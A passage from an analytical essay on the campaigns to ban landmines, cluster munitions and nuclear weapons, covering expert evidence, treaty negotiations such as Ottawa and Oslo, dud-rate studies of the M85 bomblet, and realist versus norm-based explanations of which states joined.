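A sceptical officer would object that Blagden's standard was too strict, since hardly any weapon decides a war by itself and the purpose of a minefield is to gain time. It would be more useful to know how many more men a defender would have lost without one, but this can seldom be learned from battle histories because nobody fought the same battle twice. Blagden also relied on open sources, and in many of his cases it is hard to separate the effect of anti-personnel mines from that of anti-tank mines. When he wrote that no army in Vietnam had kept full records, Australia's defence minister replied that the Australian army had recorded its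 minefields and cleared them before leaving.

The endorsements are also less impressive than they first appear. Most of the 55 officers were retired. Twelve came from Peru and seven from Slovenia, but none from the United States, Russia, China, Pakistan, Israel or either Korea. The ICRC had already called for a ban when it commissioned the work. Only two years earlier, a different panel of officers had unanimously taken the opposite view.

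The objections do little to weaken the finding that armies rarely follow their own rules. They do weaken the judgement on usefulness, but not enough to support the armies' case. A 1994 study commissioned by the Pentagon, which the ICRC quotes, also found anti-personnel mines much less useful than anti-tank mines. It found them highly valuable only under demanding assumptions, chiefly that the defender faces infantry attacking on foot at close range. Blagden had therefore shown that armies could do without anti-personnel mines in most wars, but not that they could do so in every war.

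Ten officers reviewed the study for the ICRC in 2004 and reaffirmed it. They accepted that later research had found some role for the mines, but thought other weapons or tactics could fill it. They also noted that no treaty member was known to have made developing alternatives a priority, and took this to mean that armies no longer needed alternatives. It could also mean that most members had never relied on mines.

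Haas's definition does not quite fit this group. The surgeons and deminers were recognised experts on injuries and clearance, but the campaign had little authority on tactics. The ICRC chose its policy in 1994 and looked for military evidence afterwards. The group is better described as a well-balanced expert-activist coalition, in which former soldiers like Blagden and McGrath could answer generals in military terms.

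### From Geneva to Ottawa

Governments first tried to deal with the problem through the CCW, whose 1980 protocol on mines had achieved little. The protocol did not cover civil wars, where armies and rebels used mines most, and only 57 states had joined the convention by the end of 1995. France asked for a review conference, which met in several sessions between September 1995 and May 1996.

It worked by consensus. According to the ICRC's account of the early sessions, many governments argued either that the mines they preferred already complied with the protocol or that the protocol should be changed to allow them. China resisted a rule that every mine contain enough metal for a detector to find it. States with large stocks of simple mines did not want to pay for self-destructing ones.

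The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, a 1998 report for the US Congress, describes the amended protocol that the conference finally agreed on. The protocol covered civil wars and made the side that lays mines responsible for them. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy or deactivate themselves. Armies could still use simple mines inside marked and guarded fields. Campaigners had wanted a ban but got rules for using mines properly, which Blagden's evidence suggested few armies would follow. One advantage of the amended protocol over the later treaty was that China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all eventually joined the protocol.

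While the conference was failing, campaigners had been meeting separately with governments that favoured a ban, and Canada offered to host them. Delegates from about 50 governments came to Ottawa in October 1996, expecting to agree on a general declaration. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated. He had not consulted most of them, and several allies were annoyed.

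Austria wrote a draft treaty, and preparatory meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels led to three weeks of negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. As in any stand-alone process, the organisers had set the aim in advance. At Oslo, states could settle disputed points by a two-thirds majority, and the ICBL could attend the negotiations.

According to *Authority in the Breach*, a later conference paper on the treaty, the negotiators assumed that a strict treaty without some important states would do more for the norm against landmines than a weak one that everybody signed. Many of them openly acted on this assumption. Before the Oslo meeting, the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reported that many governments and leading campaign groups would rather the United States stayed away than came to change the draft substantially. Williams wanted "a true ban treaty, without exceptions,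 reservations or loopholes".

Publicity helped too. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997 and visited victims in Bosnia that August. She died the day before the Oslo conference opened.

The delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Each member must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, although it can ask for more time to clear the land. The ICBL and Williams won the Nobel Peace Prize that October. The treaty came into force in March 1999.

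Knopf found that American protesters could push governments into nuclear talks but had little influence on the terms. The landmine campaigners did influence the terms, partly because the hosts let them into the talks and partly because a total ban was a simple demand, with no numbers to negotiate. The people who knew most about clearing mines and treating victims also supported them.

### The Korean exception

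At the United Nations in 1994, Clinton became the first major leader to call for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the American ambassador there, Madeleine Albright, returned from Angola and urged him in a confidential letter to rethink his policy. According to *Influence and Outcome*, a study of how that policy came about, someone leaked the letter to the press, which revived the public debate. That April fifteen retired generals and admirals also asked him to give up the weapon. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

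On 16 May 1996, Clinton announced a policy that accepted a worldwide ban as the goal. But until American forces had alternatives, they would go on using simple mines in Korea and self-destructing "smart" mines elsewhere.

Korea was the hardest case for the campaign. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and the Pentagon feared a sudden attack on a narrow front by a very large army, much of it infantry. According to the Pentagon's 1994 study, anti-personnel mines would probably matter in a similar situation. Blagden's evidence from the 1950–53 war was mixed. UN forces had considered mines a vital part of their defences, but Chinese infantry had often passed straight through them. The United States could not join the treaty and leave the use of mines to South Korea, which did not plan to sign, because an American general would command both armies in a war and the treaty forbids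 its members to help anyone else use mines.

In July 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and all the regional commanders signed a letter opposing a bill to ban American use of landmines. A classified Joint Chiefs report in September reportedly predicted that American casualties would rise by 15 to 35 percent without mines, depending on where the war was. Outsiders could not check the war plans behind that figure. A campaign group, Demilitarization for Democracy, replied that mines would make only a marginal difference in Korea. The army's own exercises supported both sides. In one set, advanced mines lowered friendly losses and raised enemy losses by a factor of two. In another, in 1997, friendly mines caused 45 simulated casualties, 23 of them when a unit drove over a minefield that its own aircraft had just laid.

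At Oslo the Americans asked for an exception for Korea and the right to keep smart anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused. If they had granted an exception for one dangerous border, countries such as India, Pakistan or Finland could have asked for the same. Campaigners also hoped to stigmatize the weapon, and for that it had to be unacceptable everywhere.

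Clinton then said that he would not sign, because the safety of American soldiers was "a line that I simply cannot cross". He set a goal of joining in 2006 if the Pentagon had found alternatives by then. The treaty lost its best chance of American membership with the refusal to make a concession on Korea, though a concession might not have been enough, because the dispute over anti-tank minefields would have remained.

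### The campaign's numbers

Campaigners often claimed that as many as 110 million mines lay in the ground and that they killed or injured 26,000 people a year. Both figures came from estimates by the US State Department and the United Nations, which had added up guesses for individual countries, many of them based on little evidence. The State Department's 1994 report to Congress put casualties at about 2,000 a month, or 24,000 a year. The ICRC thought that about 900 of those 2,000 died.

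Some of the most alarming numbers were calculated from other estimates. The United Nations said that clearing the world's mines would take 1,100 years and cost $33 billion. Both figures follow from the original guess of 110 million mines, at 100,000 cleared a year and $300 each, so they don't independently support it.

The estimates then fell. The State Department's 1998 report, which Rutherford cites, put the number at 59 to 69 million mines. In Mozambique, where the United Nations had once estimated two million, deminers destroyed roughly 200,000 before the country declared itself clear in 2015. By the early 2000s the campaign's own researchers put new casualties at 15,000 to 20,000 a year. Some figures also became less accurate as people repeated them. Rutherford, who lost his legs to a mine in Somalia and became a leading campaigner, wrote in his article that mines kill more than 24,000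 people a year, about twice what the ICRC's estimate implies.

There is little sign that the errors hurt the campaign. Rutherford himself lists "outrageous landmine statistics" among the things that drew government and public attention. The legal case did not depend on the incorrect figures, because the same objections apply to a weapon that kills 10,000 people a year, most of them civilians, as to one that kills twice as many.

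Counting mines probably harmed mine clearance by making the task look hopeless. In Mozambique, a UN contractor searched 2,010 kilometres of road, some of it closed for years, and found 28 mines. The amount of land people were afraid to use mattered more to them than the number of mines, and a survey can often return that land much faster than a search for millions of mines that may not exist.

### Who gave up what

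Realists, who explain what states do by power and security, argue that the governments that signed the treaty gave up little and that those that needed mines stayed out. The list of absentees supports this view. The Congressional Research Service names China, India, Russia, both Koreas, Israel, Iran, Egypt, Cuba and Finland among the states that did not take part or still saw a use for mines. Many of the signatories had no hostile neighbour, or had American forces to protect them. Signing let these governments look good with little sacrifice, and Margarita Petrova has argued that the wish for praise and a reputation for leadership was itself a strong motive.

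Price answered that this takes for granted that governments thought they could do without mines, when how they came to think so is what needs explaining. Somebody has to judge how useful a weapon is, and armies had hardly examined the usefulness of mines before the campaign. Defence ministries that called mines indispensable in 1994 had to defend that claim in public, and several governments then reversed their position. By early 1996 Austria, Belgium, Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland had given up or suspended the use of mines, although mines had not become less useful since 1994.

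Each side explains a different part of the result. Security needs predict fairly well which countries signed. Finland, for example, has a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012 and has since left. But security needs do not explain why a ban came up at all in the 1990s, or why it had no exceptions, and Rutherford makes much the same point. Some signatories also gave up more than the realist account suggests. Italy had been a leading exporter, and Britain and France had mines in their war plans. Angola signed during its civil war but kept laying mines, so the treaty did little to restrict it at first.

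Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor who had directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch during the campaign's early years, supported the ban. But in a 2000 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, he criticised the idea that the campaigners represented "international civil society" or the peoples of the world. Nobody had elected them, and in his view international campaign groups mostly talk to each other and to officials of similar education and outlook, with few links to the ordinary people they claim to speak for. He argued that international organisations treat these groups as the voice of the people to make up for their own lack of voters, and that the groups gain access in return.

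Anderson's argument is a fair warning about the rhetoric of "world opinion". Deminers can reasonably ask to be heard because they know about mines, but if they claim to speak for humanity, a government can reasonably ask who chose them. The argument does not count against the ban itself, and the treaty did have a democratic element, since most signatories needed a vote in parliament to ratify it.

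### Checking on the treaty, and on Washington

The treaty created no inspectorate. Members report each year to the United Nations on their stocks and minefields, and they can ask each other for explanations or vote to send a fact-finding mission. States are usually reluctant to accuse each other, so in 1998 the ICBL set up the Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers who report every year on which states and armed groups use, make, trade and destroy mines, and on casualties and clearance. It also covers states outside the treaty.

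Landmine Monitor's first report, published in 1999, ran to more than a thousand pages and accused three signatories, including Angola, of using mines after signing the treaty. The researchers have no right to enter military depots, so they can detect mines laid near villages more easily than hidden stockpiles. Some of their funding comes from governments they report on. Still, anyone can read their findings, and a government that denies using mines has to respond to evidence that includes named places and witnesses.

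The United States stayed outside the treaty, but its policy moved a long way towards it. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, the political scientist Bower traces this change over 25 years and attributes it to what he calls rhetorical entrapment. American officials tried to calm their critics by agreeing that mines did terrible harm to civilians. Campaigners and sympathetic members of Congress could then point to the gap between what officials said and what the army still did. To narrow the gap, officials made small concessions, which led to a search for alternatives and changes in tactics and procurement. These changes made mines easier to give up. In 2014 the Obama administration stopped buying and producing anti-personnel mines and limited their use to the Korean peninsula. Bower regards this as close to abandoning the weapon, even though American forces were still fighting abroad.

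The mechanism works only on officials who mind being caught in a contradiction. The concessions were also easier to make because American forces had barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991, as they had little reason to in the wars they fought. In January 2020 the Trump administration cancelled the 2014 limits and allowed commanders to use smart mines anywhere in the world, arguing that the restrictions put American troops at a disadvantage. The United States had never ratified the treaty, so the president could do this without notifying anyone.

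## The campaign to ban cluster munitions, 2003 to 2008

During the landmine talks, American officials argued that self-destructing mines were safe enough to keep. Manufacturers and several governments later proposed the same kind of remedy for cluster munitions, and much of the campaign against these weapons concerned whether it worked.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosive charges, called bomblets, over a wide area. Most bomblets are designed to explode when they hit the ground. Armies value the weapon because one shot can damage several vehicles or guns, which helps an outnumbered force. But it endangers everyone in the area during the attack, and bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, lie in fields and gardens until somebody disturbs them. In April 2007 a dud killed a woman in southern Lebanon while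 she was working in her garden. The 1997 landmine treaty does not cover duds, because it bans only devices designed to explode when a person touches or comes near them.

### What one salvo leaves behind

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munition Questions and Answers* (2006) describes the American M26 rocket, which carries 644 bomblets of a type called the M77. A launcher holds twelve rockets and typically fires six at a time, so one salvo delivers 6 × 644 = 3,864 bomblets. The number of duds depends on which failure rate one believes:

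| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Duds from 6 rockets | Duds from 12 rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Limit that some governments proposed | 39 | 77 |
| 5% | Pentagon report from the mid-2000s | 193 | 386 |
| 16% | Earlier Pentagon report to Congress | 618 | 1,236 |
| 23% | US General Accounting Office, for some production lots | 889 | 1,777 |
| 25% | UN clearance centre's estimate for southern Lebanon | 966 | 1,932 |

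The 25 percent figure is an estimated average for several types of bomblet. After Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006, the UN centre calculated that Israel had fired up to four million bomblets and left perhaps a million duds. By January 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*, clearance teams had destroyed about 140,000 duds, including 57,271 M77s. Israeli soldiers reported firing at least 1,800 M26 rockets, which would have held about 1.16 million M77s. The destroyed M77s are 5 percent of that total, or about 3 percent if a second battalion fired the further 1,000 rockets that soldiers described. These are minimum rates because clearance was unfinished, but they are far below 25 percent. Even at 5 percent, a launcher leaves almost 400 duds each time it fires a full load of rockets.

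### From a moratorium to a ban

In November 2003, after American and British forces had used cluster munitions in Iraq, campaign groups founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague. Many of the groups had worked on landmines. The coalition wanted armies to stop using cluster munitions until the humanitarian problems were solved, but it did not yet demand a ban. That month the members of the CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons, adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, but the protocol did not restrict any weapon.

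In 2006, Belgium became the first country to ban cluster munitions. Garcia (2012), in *Banning Evil*, credits the ban to the charity Handicap International and other Belgian groups, which overcame strong resistance from arms manufacturers. The law encouraged Norway to lead the international campaign, a role Belgium did not take on.

Norway had its own reason to distrust official failure rates. In July 2004 its delegation told a CCW meeting that it would accept no more than 1 percent duds, whatever the weather or terrain, because it believed its shells met that limit. But in tests on a Norwegian range in 2005, Norwegian shells and identical British ones had failure rates of 1.3 to 2.3 percent.

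The Lebanon war made the issue urgent. According to Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon*, it involved the heaviest use of cluster munitions since the 1991 Gulf War. In November 2006 the CCW's members, who decide by consensus, could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway announced that it would host talks elsewhere, modeled on the Ottawa process. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised that by the end of 2008 they would conclude a treaty banning cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

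That phrase left open whether some models caused acceptable harm. Britain proposed banning only models whose bomblets had no back-up self-destruct mechanism. Germany proposed to the CCW an immediate ban on using models with a "dangerous dud rate" of one percent or more. Most supporters of such exceptions had in mind the M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet.

### Testing the best bomblet

The M85 bomblet weighs 292 grams and is usually packed in an artillery shell with 48 others. If its impact fuse fails, a slow-burning charge is meant to detonate it 15 seconds after it arms. Military experts considered it among the most reliable bomblets, and its makers and users claimed failure rates below 1 percent.

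In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked that claim against what clearance teams were finding in Lebanon. Colin King had been a British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's military research institute, and Grethe Østern was a policy adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that campaigned for the ban.

Israel had not published how many bomblets it fired or where, so the researchers worked this out from what remained on the ground. At each site, a trained team searched on and below the surface for duds, and counted the empty shells and the metal parts that drop off them in flight. Each shell had held 49 bomblets, so the researchers could calculate the number of bomblets from the number of shells. They excluded duds from shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, because they wanted to measure only how often the bomblets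 themselves failed.

| Where the M85s fell | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests for the British army | 2,940 | 22 | 0.74% |
| British shells on the Norwegian range, 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian shells on the same range, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | at most 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
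| Lebanon, site at Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The failure rate in Lebanon was about ten times what the 2006 test had suggested, although conditions there favoured the weapon. The ground was mostly hard, the bomblets were fairly new, and the Israeli gunners were not under fire. Three other shells at Bafliyah had failed to open properly, and including their 43 duds would raise the rate for the whole site to 25 percent.

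The difference came largely from how the back-up charge works. A ribbon has to unwind in the air and a small slide has to move across before the bomblet is armed, and if either step fails, neither the impact fuse nor the back-up can set it off. Many duds had been dented when the shell pushed them out, and others had lost their ribbons in collisions. About half of the duds from shells that opened normally had never armed, and in the rest both the impact fuse and the back-up had failed.

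The tests could hardly have revealed this, because the Norwegian range is flat, hard gravel, where impact fuses work well and the back-up seldom comes into play. In the 2006 trial it came into play only 35 times and worked 26 times. Without any back-up charges, the test would have produced 130 duds instead of 104, a rate of 1.38 percent instead of 1.11. The good result therefore came almost entirely from the hard ground and the impact fuse, and owed little to the feature that governments wanted to write into the treaty.

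The study also undermined the German proposal, which would have counted only armed duds, on the theory that the others were harmless. If 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, of which 35 are armed, the failure rate is 7 percent, but the "dangerous" rate is 0.7 percent, so the weapon would pass under the proposal. Dullum's institute tested the theory by putting 133 unarmed duds of two types in cement mixers, one at a time, to imitate rough handling and transport. The institute had expected none to explode, but 32 did.

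The fieldwork has some weaknesses. The three sites account for only eight shells, and the researchers acknowledged that their sample was skewed, because nobody reports a strike that leaves no duds. At a true failure rate of 1 percent, about three shells in five would leave none. But six duds from a single shell would then occur about once in 100,000 shells if bomblets failed independently. Their failures are not fully independent, since a shell fired with a bigger charge spins faster and damages more of them, but the skew is still very unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Another clearance group estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 percent at a different M85 site after a quick search, and recommended a full one. The average for Lebanon may therefore have been lower than 10 percent.

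The study was also part of a campaign. Norway's foreign ministry, which had started the treaty talks, paid for the study, and its editor worked for Landmine Action, a British campaign group. But Dullum's country had bought the weapon, and his institute published a result that contradicted its expectations. Haas would expect members of an epistemic community to publish such a result, though an alliance of a bomb disposal expert, a defence scientist and a campaigner is closer to an expert-activist coalition.

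A stronger objection is that the M85 performed much better than the older American bomblets, so a treaty that allowed it and banned the rest would have removed most of the danger. King and colleagues replied that no one could enforce such a rule. Governments rarely publish their test data, a trial of 10,000 bomblets may be too small to prove a failure rate below 1 percent, and no trial can reproduce every kind of soil, vegetation and human error. They also feared that armies would use the weapon more if it were officially certified as reliable. Even a true failure rate of 1 percent would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

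### Who had to prove what

The Oslo process moved from Lima in May 2007 through Belgrade, Vienna and Wellington to Dublin, where negotiators met from 19 to 30 May 2008. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) is the main history of the process and draws on interviews with more than 90 people. John Borrie, a former New Zealand disarmament diplomat, attended many of the meetings he describes, and Norway paid for the book, so he writes as a well-placed and sympathetic observer. One chapter covers the change in the burden of proof during 2007.

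The draft treaty defined cluster munitions broadly and left room for exclusions, so a government that wanted to keep a model had to argue for it. If negotiators had started with a list of weapons to ban, campaigners would have had to show that each model caused unacceptable harm. The M85 study hurt governments seeking exclusions more than it would have under a list, because they had to provide evidence for their models.

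The landmine campaigners had also demanded in public debate that armies show why they needed mines, but the Oslo process built the same demand into the structure of the legal text.

Article 2 of the final convention defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions that release only flares, smoke or chaff (strips that confuse radar), those with purely electrical or electronic effects, and those made exclusively for air defence. One further exclusion covers weapons that meet five conditions at once. A shell full of M85s fails all of them:

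| Condition | M85 shell |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | 0.29 kilograms |
| Each can detect and attack a single target | No sensor |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Burning charge, not electronic |
| Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it | None |

Weapons that pass include German and French-Swedish artillery shells that each release two submunitions with sensors for finding armoured vehicles. Their owners had thus kept the weapons they most wanted, with little evidence that they were reliable, since firing enough of these expensive shells to prove it would cost too much. But the limit on the number of submunitions makes this matter less. If both submunitions in a shell fail, they leave two duds, while a shell full of M85s that worked normally left about five in Lebanon. The drafters had replaced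 an unverifiable failure rate with features that anyone can check by taking the weapon apart.

### Fighting beside states that keep the weapon

American allies worried about the draft treaty's ban on helping anyone use cluster munitions, because the United States, which had stayed away from the talks, intended to go on using them. A British or Canadian officer in a joint headquarters might commit a crime by planning an operation in which American aircraft dropped them. In February 2008 the Cluster Munition Coalition accused nine governments of trying to weaken the text to benefit the United States.

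The compromise was Article 21. Members must urge other states to join, tell those states about members' obligations under the convention, and do their best to discourage them from using the weapon. Members' forces may still take part in joint operations with states that might use it. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions themselves, and may not expressly ask for them when they alone choose the munition. So an officer from a member state can call for American air support even if the aircraft might drop cluster bombs, as long as he does not choose them.

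The wording did not settle whether a member may let the United States store the weapons on its territory. Human Rights Watch argued that the ban on assistance still applied, while some allies read the article more loosely. The landmine treaty has no such clause, and its ban on assistance had been an obstacle over Korea.

Article 21 weakened the stigma that campaigners wanted, because it lets members fight alongside states that may use the weapon. Without it, several NATO governments might have refused to sign. In Dublin, 107 states adopted the text on 30 May 2008, and 94 signed the convention in Oslo that December, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan. It came into force in August 2010.

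### Washington keeps the 1 percent rule

Three weeks after the Dublin conference, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, signed a policy based on a standard the negotiators had rejected. After 2018, American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, senior commanders could approve the use of others. In 2006 the United States had 369,576 M26 rockets in its active stockpile, and every published failure rate for their bomblets exceeded 1 percent.

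The American policy counted only bomblets that had armed, as the German proposal did. By that measure the M85 would have easily passed the 2006 Norwegian test, with nine armed duds out of 9,408, or 0.1 percent. In Lebanon, where about half the duds were armed, the rate of armed duds was about 5 percent. The policy required bomblets to meet the limit in all the conditions in which forces would use them, which is stricter than a test on gravel if compliance can be checked. Industry did not produce enough replacements in time, and in November 2017 the Pentagon dropped the deadline and let commanders keep using the old stock.

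The United States also kept negotiating in the CCW, where Russia, China and India took part. A draft protocol there would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. In November 2011 about fifty states, with the campaigners' support, rejected it as a retreat from the 2008 convention. They had good reason, since a second treaty would have given legal approval to weapons like the M85. As a result, the states with the largest stocks accepted no limit, even on their oldest and least reliable bomblets.

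### Praise, shame or spare weapons

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that shame mattered less in the early stages of both the landmine and the cluster munition bans, although campaigners often say that they shame governments into joining treaties. She looked at when governments first made statements or adopted policies in favour of a comprehensive ban, and concluded that the early supporters mostly wanted to lead and to receive credit for it. In her view, opposition from the great powers helped, because a small state such as Norway could lead negotiations that the United States was boycotting but could hardly have led ones that the United States was running.

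Britain was harder to persuade. It had fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, and its defence ministry said commanders had assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent. In March 2007 it withdrew its older cluster munitions but kept the M85, and then argued that a ban should exempt weapons of that kind. On 28 May 2008, two days before the Dublin conference ended, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions.

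In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), Petrova attributes this reversal to a combination of pressure and reward. The entrapment resembles what Bower found in American landmine policy. Britain had defended the M85 as a weapon that spared civilians, and could not easily keep it once the evidence from Lebanon contradicted that defence. The enticement was the chance to be seen as a champion of the treaty instead of its main obstacle. Article 21 probably also made the ban easier to accept, because British forces could still fight beside Americans after Britain gave up its cluster munitions.

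The cluster munitions ban also gives some support to the realist view of the landmine treaty, that governments ban only weapons they can spare. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Romania, which all lie close to Russia, also stayed out. Many of the signatories had never owned a cluster munition.

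But some members gave up a good deal. According to an annex to *M85*, Norway's 53,000 cluster shells made up 40 percent of its artillery ammunition. France withdrew a shell whose 63 bomblets had self-destruct devices. Garcia points out that cluster munitions, unlike landmines, were a substantial part of the major powers' arsenals. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, therefore rejects the claim that only militarily useless weapons are banned.

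Realists can still reply that a country may not expect to need a useful weapon. In 2008 few West European governments were planning for a large land war, and they could rely on American firepower if one came. Praise could then be enough to persuade them to join, because they expected to lose little by doing so. That expected loss could also rise again. Lithuania, which borders Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, joined the convention but left it in March 2025.

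## The campaign to ban nuclear weapons, 2007 to 2026

No government has given up nuclear weapons under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whereas some of the governments that signed the landmine and cluster munition treaties gave up weapons they owned and had planned to use. Supporters of the nuclear treaty pressed for it knowing that the countries with nuclear weapons would stay away, and all nine remain outside it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

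### Why ban a weapon whose owners would not join

The campaign grew out of frustration with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In exchange, every other member promises never to acquire any and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. Members review the treaty every five years and try to reach consensus on the result, but they failed to do so in 2005.

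That year Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician, proposed a new campaign modeled on the one against landmines. He belonged to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors that had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Colleagues in Melbourne took up his idea and launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in April 2007.

At first ICAN asked for a nuclear weapons convention, a treaty under which nuclear-armed countries would negotiate the removal of their own arsenals, but those countries had no interest. By 2010, as three founders recount in *ICAN's Origins* (Hawkins, Sweeney and Ruff, 2019), the campaign had settled on a smaller step, a ban treaty that countries without nuclear weapons would write on their own.

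The founders believed that the landmine and cluster munition treaties had influenced even the powers that rejected them, and they expected a nuclear ban to do the same. They thought it would make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. Voters in countries under American protection would then ask why their governments hosted the bombs or relied on them, and banks would stop financing the manufacturers. Eventually the nuclear-armed states would find their arsenals too expensive and too politically damaging to keep, and would negotiate. Tilman Ruff, a doctor and one of the founders, sums up this sequence as "stigmatise – prohibit – eliminate". Campaigners wrote in *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons* (Just Security, 2017) that they wanted "less an instrument of surveillance and sanction" than a way to make pariahs of states that kept the weapons.

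The founders also claimed, wrongly, that no type of weapon had ever been controlled without a ban. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to under 15,000 by 2017, through agreements between Washington and Moscow and cuts that each made on its own. The landmine precedent was also weaker than the founders thought. The United States softened its policy on mines, but its forces had hardly used them since 1991, whereas nuclear-armed governments regard their arsenals as the basis of their security. The founders had a better argument about who could act, because under the NPT a country without nuclear weapons could do little about other countries' arsenals except complain at review conferences every five years.

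Norway, which had just led the cluster munitions talks, gave ICAN a grant that helped it staff an international office in Geneva. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists what campaigners need to influence security policy: uncertainty among policymakers, a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and partnerships with states. ICAN had most of these, but the nuclear powers were certain about their policy.

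### What the experts told the diplomats

Three governments gave the campaign its platform by hosting conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Norway's conference, in Oslo in March 2013, drew 127 states. Mexico's, in Nayarit in February 2014, drew 146, according to the chair's summary of the *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014). Austria's, in Vienna that December, drew 158. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT boycotted the first two conferences, but the United States and Britain attended the third.

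Doctors and relief workers spoke about the medical response to a nuclear attack. The Hiroshima bomb killed or injured about 270 of the city's 300 doctors and more than nine in ten of its nurses. Robin Coupland, the Red Cross surgeon who had described mine wounds in 1991, and a colleague concluded in 2009 that no international organisation could give survivors of a nuclear attack much help. The Oslo conference ended with a similar finding, that no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency.

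Climate research gave distant countries a reason to worry about a regional nuclear war. In 2007 a group of American climate scientists modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each dropped fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. They estimated that fires would send about five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out, and that the soot would cool the world by more than one degree for several years. IPPNW added estimates of the damage to harvests and warned in 2013 that two billion people might be at risk of famine. These results depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from the same war and found that far less soot would rise that high, with little effect on the world's climate. The original group replied that the Los Alamos team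 had assumed too little fuel in the cities. Neither the laboratory nor IPPNW, which is committed to abolition, is a neutral source, and the question remains open.

ICAN also gave delegates data on accidents and close calls. In 2014 researchers at Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, compiled 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which error or misjudgement brought nuclear weapons close to being used. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

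The argument from these cases is that a small yearly chance of nuclear war adds up over time. If the chance were 1 percent each year, independent of other years, the chance of getting through a century without a nuclear war would be about 37 percent (0.99 to the power of 100). With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, that would rise to about 90 percent. Both yearly figures are invented. Nobody can measure the real one, and the 13 close calls show only that it is above zero.

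The conclusion also assumes that the risk stays constant. If it started at 1 percent a year and fell by a tenth every year, the total chance of a war would stay below 10 percent however long the weapons existed. Arms controllers can therefore accept the evidence and still argue for safer arsenals, provided the risk keeps falling.

The hosts arranged the meetings so that this evidence could lead to action. Survivors from Hiroshima and from nuclear test sites spoke alongside the specialists. The host wrote up the findings instead of negotiating a final text, which every delegation could have diluted. Austria issued its *Report and Summary of Findings of the Conference* (2014) under its sole responsibility. Tanaka (2014), in *Vienna conference closes*, reported that it mentioned both a ban and the gradual approach the nuclear powers preferred.

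### The same facts, used for stability and for abolition

The experts who influenced the 1972 missile defence treaty also considered the effects of nuclear war, but they took deterrence for granted and asked how to make it safer. The humanitarian conferences used similar facts to argue against deterrence itself. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who organised the Vienna meeting, wrote in his slides that the findings challenged "the logic and legitimacy" of deterrence.

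| Evidence | An arms controller's conclusion | The ban campaign's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No city could treat its wounded | Leaders will be afraid to start a war as long as both sides can retaliate | No use of the weapon can be humane or lawful |
| Soot might cause famine far away | Cut numbers and avoid targeting cities | Countries without the weapon have a right to ban it |
| False alarms and accidents happen | Install hotlines and locks, and give leaders more time to decide | No arsenal can stay safe for ever |

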